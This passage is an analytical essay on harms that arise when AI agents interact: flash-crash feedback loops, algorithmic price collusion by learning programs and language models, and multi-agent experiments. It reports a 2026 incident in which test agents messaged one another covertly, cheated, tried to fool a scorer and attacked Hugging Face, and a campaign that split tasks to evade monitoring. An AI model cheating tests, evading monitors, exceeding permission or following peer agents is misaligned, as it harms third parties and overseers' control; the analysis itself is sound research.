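Both tools bind every trader at once, which no single principal could do. Bernardi and colleagues' scheme classes them as a defence because they act after the fall has started but before it does most of its damage.

The limits on single shares had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. Trading paused nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Many of the funds fell much further than the shares inside them. Trading firms normally prevent this by comparing a fund's price with the value of its holdings, but they couldn't do so reliably while some of those holdings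 were paused or hadn't opened. Some firms pulled back from trading, and the funds fell further and hit their own limits. The pauses protected individual shares from one-cent trades but made it harder to price everything connected to a paused share.

Regulators and exchanges later changed how paused shares reopen. In February 2020 the exchanges also removed the double-width bands that had applied to some securities at the opening and close.

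The market-wide halts were used a few weeks later, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. On 16 March this happened almost as soon as the market opened. The index never reached the 13% threshold, but it closed lower than at the halt on three of the four days, including 16 March, when it closed down 12%.

This doesn't mean that the halts failed. In 2010 prices fell because of the selling itself, so a few seconds without trading were enough to break the feedback loop and let prices recover. In March 2020 investors had a good reason to sell, which a 15-minute halt couldn't remove. It is hard to say how much worse those days would have been without halts, since no comparable market stayed open.

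### What AI agents might change

The loop in the model gets stronger when more programs respond to a fall by selling, or when each responds more strongly. AI agents could increase or decrease either one.

Suppose a market has four traders. When the price falls by 1, two of them sell, each pushing it down by a further 0.3, and two buy because shares have become cheaper, each pushing it up by 0.2. The net effect is a further fall of 0.2, which triggers a smaller fall in turn, and the total comes to only 1.25. If the two buyers switch to the same AI model as the sellers and start to trade as they do, a fall of 1 causes a further fall of 1.2, and each fall after that is larger than the last. Each buyer may have had a good reason to switch, since the model might be better on average. This would be a correlated failure, as with the bank whose five fraud-detection agents shared a blind spot, except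 that here the traders also react to one another.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models and data could take similar positions and then act alike under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to bring it about. That would belong with self-originated goals if nobody had asked for it, but it could also follow from an instruction to maximise profit. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring financial firms' use of AI, including their dependence on a small number of suppliers. Neither body reported a crash that AI agents had caused.

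Experiments with language models give a more mixed picture. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated an earlier laboratory study of herding, using language models in place of finance professionals. Each participant got some private information about an asset's value, saw what others had done, and chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The models mostly relied on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had, which would weaken a feedback loop. But by guiding the models to maximise profit, the researchers could get them to herd in situations where following others is profitable.

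In 2025, the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated market in which language models were instructed to trade as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The models kept to their assigned strategies even when doing so lost money. The market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. Lopez-Lira saw a risk in the models' consistency, since many agents with similar instructions might respond to the same event in the same way.

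Together, these results suggest that the instructions matter at least as much as the model. This gives some support to the faulty delegation view, because principals write the instructions. But a fund manager who tells an agent to sell when prices fall is giving an ordinary instruction, which becomes dangerous only when enough other managers give it too, as with the fourth program in the model.

The agents in the experiments also traded in turn or in rounds, whereas the sell program and the high-frequency traders in 2010 reacted to one another continuously, which is what made the crash so violent. Language models are too slow to replace the fastest programs, but an agent could easily take over Waddell & Reed's decision at 2:32 to choose a selling program and set its limits. If several firms' agents made that choice on the same volatile afternoon, each might pick a sensible program for the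 size of its own sale, and none would know about the other sales.

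## Harm when delegation works as intended: algorithms that keep prices high

When pricing programs keep prices high, every firm that uses one can gain, and buyers, who delegated nothing, bear the loss. In the flash crash, by contrast, some of the firms whose programs took part lost money. Each seller tells its pricing program to earn as much as it can, and the program does. Because no seller has a reason to complain, this is the hardest harm to classify as faulty delegation.

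By 2015, over a third of the vendors in a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which cites the study.

### Why neither seller cuts its price

Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between sellers. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. At a high price they split the customers, and each earns 10 per period. If one charges slightly less, it takes all the customers and earns 20. The other then drops its price to cost and keeps it there, so neither earns anything afterwards.

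Undercutting is therefore worth 20. The value of holding the price depends on how much a station cares about later profits. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. Then 10 in the next period is worth 10*d* now, 10 in the period after that is worth 10*d*², and holding the price forever is worth

10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + … = 10/(1 − *d*).

Holding pays at least as well as undercutting when 10/(1 − *d*) is at least 20, so when *d* is at least one half.

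| Weight on the next period (*d*) | Value of holding the price | Value of undercutting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 20 | Undercut |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 | Hold |
| 0.95 | 200 | 20 | Hold |

The stations never have to speak. Each only has to see the other's price and expect a cut to bring a response.

Automation makes high prices easier to sustain because a period is the time a rival takes to react. A station that undercuts the one across the road keeps all the customers for a month if the rival's manager checks prices once a month, but only for a few minutes if a program checks every few minutes. With periods that short, the weight on the next period is close to 1.

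Keeping prices high is harder with more sellers. If *n* sellers share the 20, each earns 20/*n* by holding but can still take the whole 20 once, so *d* must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is two thirds for three sellers and 0.9 for ten. Older laboratory studies with people often found tacit collusion with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more, though some newer studies have found it with three or four.

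### Programs that learned to punish a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would find this strategy by themselves. They simulated a market with two sellers, each using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a table that estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging a certain price after a certain pair of prices in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 such pairs, and so 3,375 entries.

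After each period, the program updates the entry it just used. Suppose the entry is 4, the program earns 0.3, and the best entry for the next situation is 4.4. The program gives the next period a weight of 0.95, so its new estimate is 0.3 + 0.95 × 4.4 = 4.48. It moves the entry 15% of the way there, to about 4.07. If the rival responds to a price cut, the next situation has low entries, and the estimate for cutting the price falls. The programs pick prices at random at first, then experiment less over time. The researchers gave them no knowledge of the market, no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate.

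Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit a single owner of both sellers would make. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of many settings of the learning method, and the average profit ranged from 70% to 90% across settings. If a seller would earn 10 under competition and 20 under joint ownership, a result of 85% means it earns 18.5.

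High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn how to compete. So the researchers took programs that had settled on a price and forced one of them to cut it for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first lost money by doing so. For example, when both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, the second program dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the first cut, and the program that cut first lost 3–4% of its long-run profit.

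They also took away the reason to hold the price. In their market, holding the price is worthwhile only if the weight on the next period is above about 0.4, compared with one half in the petrol example. When they lowered that weight to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price cut, also priced almost competitively. Together these tests are strong evidence that the high prices depended on the expected response to a cut.

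The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. This decline fits the theory, but it seems slower than among people.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it. No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in each station's pricing. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

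A station that adopts software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as being better managed. To account for this, the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect local conditions.

Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations that had competitors. In 2020 Assad and co-authors put the average rise at 9% in an earlier version of the paper. The most telling comparison was between places with exactly two stations:

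| Local market | Change in margins after adoption (2020 version) |
|---|---|
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

A margin of, say, 8 cents a litre would become just over 10.

Margins didn't rise at stations without competitors, or at stations that adopted the software while their only rival didn't. Better demand prediction should have raised margins in both cases, which suggests that the gain elsewhere came from the way two programs respond to each other, as in the simulations. But the researchers inferred adoption from prices, so they couldn't tell whose software a station ran. Two neighbours may have bought it from the same supplier, which matters a great deal for the law.

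### Language models as sellers

Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools built on generative AI. To see how such tools might behave, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024, last updated August 2026).

Each of two sellers handed its pricing to a separate copy of GPT-4 for 300 periods. In every period the model received the seller's costs, up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority. They didn't mention cooperation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was also a computer.

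Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed only in a few lines at the end of the opening paragraph. The first repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices and said that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. They ran each version 21 times.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions, but they were much higher with the first. With that version, the two sellers together earned close to what a single owner would have made, and in some runs the price exceeded the one a single owner would choose. When the researchers asked models given the first version whether a lower price would sell more, the models consistently said yes, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the higher prices.

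The models' notes suggest one cause of the high prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and most of these came from models with the first set of instructions. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to earlier points about 3,000 times, each time replacing one model's notes with a sentence such as a warning that drastic price drops could start a price war. The models then set substantially higher prices. Avoiding a price war was therefore one reason the models set high prices, though probably not the only one, because only 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war.

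Fish and colleagues have since found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automated process rewrote the sellers' instructions to increase profit. Without the rewriting, prices were unstable and the sellers colluded only on average. With rewritten instructions, they kept prices steady and shared the profit more evenly, even in markets they hadn't encountered before. The new instructions included rules such as keeping a constant relative discount and avoiding ties. A firm that improved its prompts this way would be doing ordinary engineering, without any intention to collude.

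*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also found that two identical, patient language models kept prices above the competitive level. But prices rose less when the sellers differed in patience or in how much data they had. Differences in model size didn't have this effect.

### Criticisms and replies

The oldest objection is that learning takes too long. In a typical setting, the programs of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if a seller changed its price every five minutes. The researchers reply that profits start to rise long before then, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. Such training helps only in part. When they paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating, but it recovered in less than a tenth of the original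 learning time.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to language models, because they come already trained. The sellers in the GPT-4 experiment reached high prices within 300 periods, which is less than a year for a firm that changes its prices once a day.

Critics also ask whether the results depend on putting identical programs against each other. Calvano and colleagues raised this concern themselves, because programs of the same type may coordinate more easily. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold when sellers use different pricing programs, while *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that some differences weaken collusion. Both findings can be true if differences lower prices but still leave them above the competitive level. How much this protects buyers depends on how different real sellers are. Shops differ in their data and in how long they will tolerate losses,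 but many may rent the same few models.

A harder criticism to answer is that the results depend on the setup. A few lines of instructions changed prices substantially in the GPT-4 experiment, and Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell below 60% when another seller kept entering and leaving the market. Some of the follow-up studies are also small. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), for example, tested pairs of GPT-4o sellers with three runs for each set of instructions. The main experiments also use the same stylised model of how customers choose, so they are not fully independent of one another. Fish and colleagues still found the effect after adding random noise and unequal demand, but every simulated market is far simpler than a real one.

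The German study is valuable because it observed real stations and real customers, although it couldn't look inside the programs. Together, the two kinds of evidence now make a fairly strong case that pricing programs can sustain high prices without instructions to do so, but how often they do it is unknown.

Pricing software may also lower prices in some cases. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, lists its supporters' arguments. Some evidence suggests that landlords who use it lower their rents faster in a downturn. Some theoretical models suggest that better forecasts make a cartel less stable, because a seller who can predict a busy period knows when cheating would be most profitable.

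### Whose instructions were at fault?

No resident could have prevented the jam at the planning office, but either petrol station could end the high prices by charging less. The German figures are consistent with this, since margins didn't rise where only one of two stations had adopted the software. So if a fourth category uses the single-actor test and includes only harms that no single party could have prevented, it leaves out tacit collusion between two sellers, which a category defined by interaction would include.

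The single-actor test is misleading here, though, because it leaves out that a station that permanently cuts its price gives up 10 per period and ends up with nothing. A new owner would face the same choice, so the harm is structural as well as emergent.

The case for calling this faulty delegation is stronger than it was for the planning office. The danger is foreseeable, because anyone who asks a language model to maximise long-run profit can now read what happened in the experiments. The principal, who writes the model's instructions, can also take a precaution. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested a simple instruction to avoid tacit collusion that didn't explain how to do so. Two patient models with this instruction set prices 29% below the competitive level, while comparable models without it priced above that level.

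Sellers have no duty to take the precaution, because they don't owe their customers a low price. In the experiment, the instruction also pushed prices to 29% below the competitive level, where sellers would earn less than competitors normally do. A seller who added it alone would be giving up profit for its customers' benefit. The delegation becomes faulty only if a rule requires sellers to compete, and competition law mostly doesn't contain one.

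### Why antitrust cases need an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two petrol station owners who agree on a price break this law even if they never carry out the plan, but they don't break it if they only watch each other's signs and never undercut each other, because there is no agreement. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described this kind of coordination, known as tacit collusion, as not in itself unlawful.

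European law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without a full agreement, but these still require some form of contact between the firms. A firm may lawfully adapt to what it sees its competitors do.

There are reasons for this restraint. A station owner who doesn't cut the price for fear of a price war is making a sensible business decision, and a court could hardly order the owner to ignore the competitor across the road. It would instead have to set the right price and revise it as costs changed. Calvano and colleagues add that authorities have been lenient partly because they thought tacit collusion was very difficult for people. If programs achieve it more easily, a policy that was reasonable for human sellers will miss more harm than it used to.

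The European Commission holds firms responsible for their algorithms. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant who works under the firm's direction. A firm that takes part in illegal pricing remains liable even if a program set the price. US officials take a similar position. Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," in a remark quoted by Fish and colleagues.

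Holding owners responsible for what their pricing programs do stops them from blaming the program, but it doesn't make any more conduct illegal. Owners who agree to fix prices are liable even if their programs carry out the plan. But if two programs arrive at the same prices by themselves, the owners aren't liable, because the conduct they are responsible for is legal.

Tacit collusion could be easier to prove when programs set prices than when people do. Calvano and colleagues point out that an authority could obtain a pricing program and test it in a simulation of the industry, as they did when they forced a price cut, which is impossible with a human manager. With language models, investigators could also read the instructions and the model's written reasoning. But proof of tacit collusion is useful in court only if the law prohibits it. The present rules may even encourage secrecy. Fish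 and colleagues note that a large law firm has advised clients not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might see it as communicating with competitors.

### RealPage and the rent-setting software

The best-known lawsuit over pricing algorithms concerns a different arrangement, in which competitors use the same company's software. The company, RealPage, is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, AIRM and YieldStar, collected confidential data from many landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewals and expected occupancy, and used these data to recommend rents to competing landlords.

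The department and several states sued in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants. They alleged that the landlords had agreed to share sensitive data through RealPage, and that each had agreed to use the software as RealPage had designed it, which aligned their prices. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew the software had this effect. The software had "guardrails" that overrode its normal recommendations in ways that tended to push rents up, and competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings.

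RealPage and the department settled in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. For a landlord who wants a recommended rent for a two-bedroom flat, its main terms work like this:

- **When the software calculates the rent**, it can generally use only the landlord's own data and information that is open to the public.
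- **When RealPage trains the underlying models**, it can use confidential data from other landlords only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. The existing models can't distinguish between areas smaller than a state.
- **When the landlord receives the recommendation**, RealPage can't make it difficult to reject. Any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.

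RealPage also can't organise discussions of pricing strategy among landlords, and an outside monitor will check its compliance for three years.

Renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators of apartment buildings. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. The outcome also includes new rules for one supplier, but no court has decided whether the software raised rents illegally.

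### The New York and California statutes

New York was the first state to ban this kind of software for setting rents, under a law that took effect on 15 December 2025. According to Paul Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*, a landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which involves using data from several landlords. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* (2025) adds that the law prohibits companies from operating or licensing such software.

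RealPage sued before the law took effect, arguing that the law's limits on recommendations violate the constitutional protection of free speech. A federal judge in Manhattan found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed and granted a preliminary injunction, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The injunction stops the state's attorney general from enforcing part of the law while the case continues. The attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

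California's law, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all industries. It concerns any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out that the sellers acted independently.

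Both laws address shared software. New York's applies only if the software uses data from more than one landlord, and California's only if several sellers use the same method and there is also an agreement or coercion. Two sellers who each build their own program and feed it only public prices would break neither law, however high their prices went.

### One vendor or separate programs

Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe hub-and-spoke collusion, in which firms coordinate through a shared software supplier and don't need to talk to one another. Regulators knew this pattern long before AI, and RealPage's alleged conduct resembles it. If the allegations are true, the landlords signed up knowing that the software would align their rents, which is closer to malicious use than to emergent harm.

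| Arrangement | What connects the sellers | Who could end it | Position in US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers send confidential data to one vendor, which recommends prices to all of them | Pooled data and a shared design | The vendor, by separating the data | An agreement with the vendor can be illegal |
| Sellers rent the same language model, which sees only public prices | Similar responses to similar situations | Perhaps the model's developer, by changing how it responds | Probably legal without an agreement |
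| Sellers run separate programs, which see only public prices | Each program's response to the others' prices | Any seller, at its own expense | Legal without an agreement |

The last row is the clearest case of emergent harm. It involves no shared information, no common supplier and no plan, and the price is high only because the programs respond to one another.

The middle row is harder to classify. Two sellers who rent the same model haven't shared any secrets, but identical models may coordinate more easily than different ones. The arrangement could also turn into the one in the first row if the developer trained the model on the sellers' requests. One seller's private costs and plans might then influence the advice its competitor received, even though neither seller had agreed to that. Fish and colleagues made sure that the developers of their models didn't train on the sellers' requests,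 but they leave open whether this is a realistic concern.

An investigator can't tell from prices alone which arrangement produced them. If margins at two German petrol stations rise by 28%, their prices look the same whether the stations share a supplier or have never had any contact. To tell the difference, an authority would need to see the contracts, the data each program receives and the instructions its owner gave it.

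## Groups of language-model agents: experiments and incidents

The pricing experiments with language models took place in simulated markets. It is less clear whether today's agents already cause harm by interacting in real use, and there are good reasons to doubt that this happens often.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function that lets an agent do something outside the model, such as search for tickets, edit a file or send a payment. The share of downloads that went to tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65%. But software accounted for about 90% of downloads, and Stein considers the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical". Stein lists possible harms, including agents flooding government websites, similar to the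 planning office example, and financial agents all withdrawing money at once.

That judgement comes from Stein's review of earlier work. The tool data can't confirm or refute it, because downloads show what agents can do but not how often they interact.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (August 2026) that organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. They described interaction between different organisations' agents as only beginning, so their warnings about it are mostly forecasts.

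Agents can also interact without anyone deliberately connecting them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that by the end of 2026 one coding agent, Claude Code, would write over 20% of the public changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When two people's agents edit the same project, the agents are interacting, even if their owners have never heard of each other.

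### A team that checks less than one agent

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

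No program could catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients and also keep to $1,000 per patient, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. Catching 27 cases costs at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. A program that keeps to $1,000 per patient can treat at most 14 people, so it misses at least half the cases.

In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

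More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In another task, the agents built a news recommender meant to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Testing a model alone therefore doesn't show how safely a team of its copies will work, and neither does testing the team on a different task.

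To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they noticed less often that it had missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Each coder kept to its own part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders at an emergency each leave the helping to someone else.

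Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it has two weaknesses. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

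Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work.

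The missed patients are an emergent harm, since the same model working alone would have caught more of them. But the team's operator can add a safety lead with a few lines of instructions. Like the retailer's order war, this case supports classifying the harm as faulty delegation. The operator only needs to know that instructions that work for one agent may not work for nine.

### The Hugging Face incident

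The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also involved one organisation's agents, but far more of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is the main outside account. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

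In an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI hadn't released, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

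The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the hidden codes by cheating. But they thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how codes were obtained, so the attack couldn't have raised any agent's score.

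The agents divided up the work. One of them issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research to be widely useful and were inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because nobody had authorised it to act against Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

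OpenAI accepts that it could have prevented much of this. It hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for released products, and its monitoring of the models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance.

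METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the evidence about responsibility comes mostly from OpenAI. That evidence is credible where OpenAI admits mistakes. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the agents is weaker, because it improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

### Which category fits the incident?

Malicious use is the poorest fit, because no person wanted to attack Hugging Face, so there is no hostile user to identify or punish. OpenAI did ask its models to hack, but only to attack software set up for the test.

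Most of the ways to prevent the attack involved better delegation by OpenAI, which gave agents tasks they couldn't complete, didn't train them well enough to stop safely, and supervised them too little. The incident also easily passes the single-actor test, because OpenAI alone could have stopped it in several ways. But calling it faulty delegation leaves out the agents' own conduct. Nobody told them to attack another company, and many recognised that they had no permission. An employee who broke into a competitor's office to finish an assignment would be at fault even if badly supervised.

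That conduct suggests self-originated goals, the category in which Chocron and colleagues put the incident. The fit is imperfect because the goal of passing the test came from training. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing hidden files and system settings had increased during an earlier training run, which had reinforced them. The case therefore resembles that of the boat-racing agent that chased points instead of finishing the race. Some agents also adopted goals from other agents, rather than from a principal or themselves. The category also leaves out OpenAI's decision to run the tests without its usual monitoring.

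The case for emergent harm rests on what the agents did together. METR judged that the agents reached several milestones in their cheating research that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that the group made individual agents' misconduct worse, since agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

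But Anderson also notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Unlike the agents that jammed the planning office, these agents weren't harmless alone, so the group may have amplified existing misconduct. Measuring how much the group added would require a comparison with the same agents working in isolation.

I think the incident is best described as faulty delegation by OpenAI and self-originated goals in its agents, both made worse by interaction. It doesn't need a fourth category, because OpenAI is responsible and can apply the remedies. But one of those remedies is that OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. A classification that ignored interaction would miss this remedy, because it would make little sense for an agent working alone.

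Interaction between agents can also help someone who intends harm. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude for a spying campaign in 2025. One agent split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and passed them to other agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the tasks. This is plainly malicious use, but a check on each agent's task could miss it because each task looks harmless on its own, just as a check on each resident's comment would miss the jam at the planning office.

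### One agent for each user

In each of the cases so far, one organisation ran all the agents. A harm that appears only when different people each bring their own agent would be better evidence for a separate category, because no single person or organisation would control the whole group.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment much like the booking server case. Agents had to get their jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

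Paliskara and colleagues studied the problem more systematically, with 77 scenarios in which several users shared a limited resource. In one arrangement, each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. In the other, a single agent served everyone. In one scenario, four researchers wanted to run jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) on a shared budget of 100 million. Each told their agent which jobs mattered and why, and the agents had to decide whose work to drop.

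| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5, one agent per user | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for adding code before a release: value of the code added, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
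| Full clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with the patients they displaced rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured one user's special request, such as eating early because of medication, about twice as often as separate agents did.

The causes varied. In the computing-budget scenario, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. Some models, though not Opus 5, cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, so a group could score well even when one of its members was harmed. In the meal and trip scenarios, users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent often had not read them when it paid.

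Comparing these teams with a single agent changes two things at once, because one agent serving everyone has no rival principals and has all the information in one place. In the clinic, when patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, separate agents did almost as well as a single agent for three of the five models tested. Conflicting interests therefore explain only part of the gap. A team of separate agents all serving one user would have helped to measure that part, but the experiment didn't include one.

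The remedies are better evidence about the categories, because they show who would have to act:

- **Computing budget.** The researchers added an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others. This improved results at every team size. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users did better than a single agent serving everyone.
- **Code queue.** Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one, provided that all of them knew the release manager's order of priority.
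- **Clinic.** Stricter instructions to every agent, such as not accepting a substitute for a same-day visit, raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5.
- **Meals and trips.** The platform blocked an agent from paying until it had read its messages. When the researchers reran orders that had failed, this rescued 73% of them for Opus 5, compared with 46% for a rerun without the change.

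The clinic case fits faulty delegation fairly well, since a patient could tell their own agent to insist on a same-day visit. The other three remedies need someone with authority over all the users, or at least over the platform they share. A researcher can't make other people's agents respect an order of priority. A user can tell their own agent to read its messages before paying, but this mostly protects the other users, so the user has little reason to think of it.

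This supports a separate category, but only indirectly. The researchers changed all the agents at once, added a leader or changed the platform, but they didn't test what happens if one user improves their instructions while the others don't, as the single-actor test requires. They also used AI models to help write the scenarios, and chose ones in which users' requests compete. Paliskara and colleagues note that nobody can count on a shared workspace having a leader, so this remedy, the easiest one, may be unavailable where people need it most.

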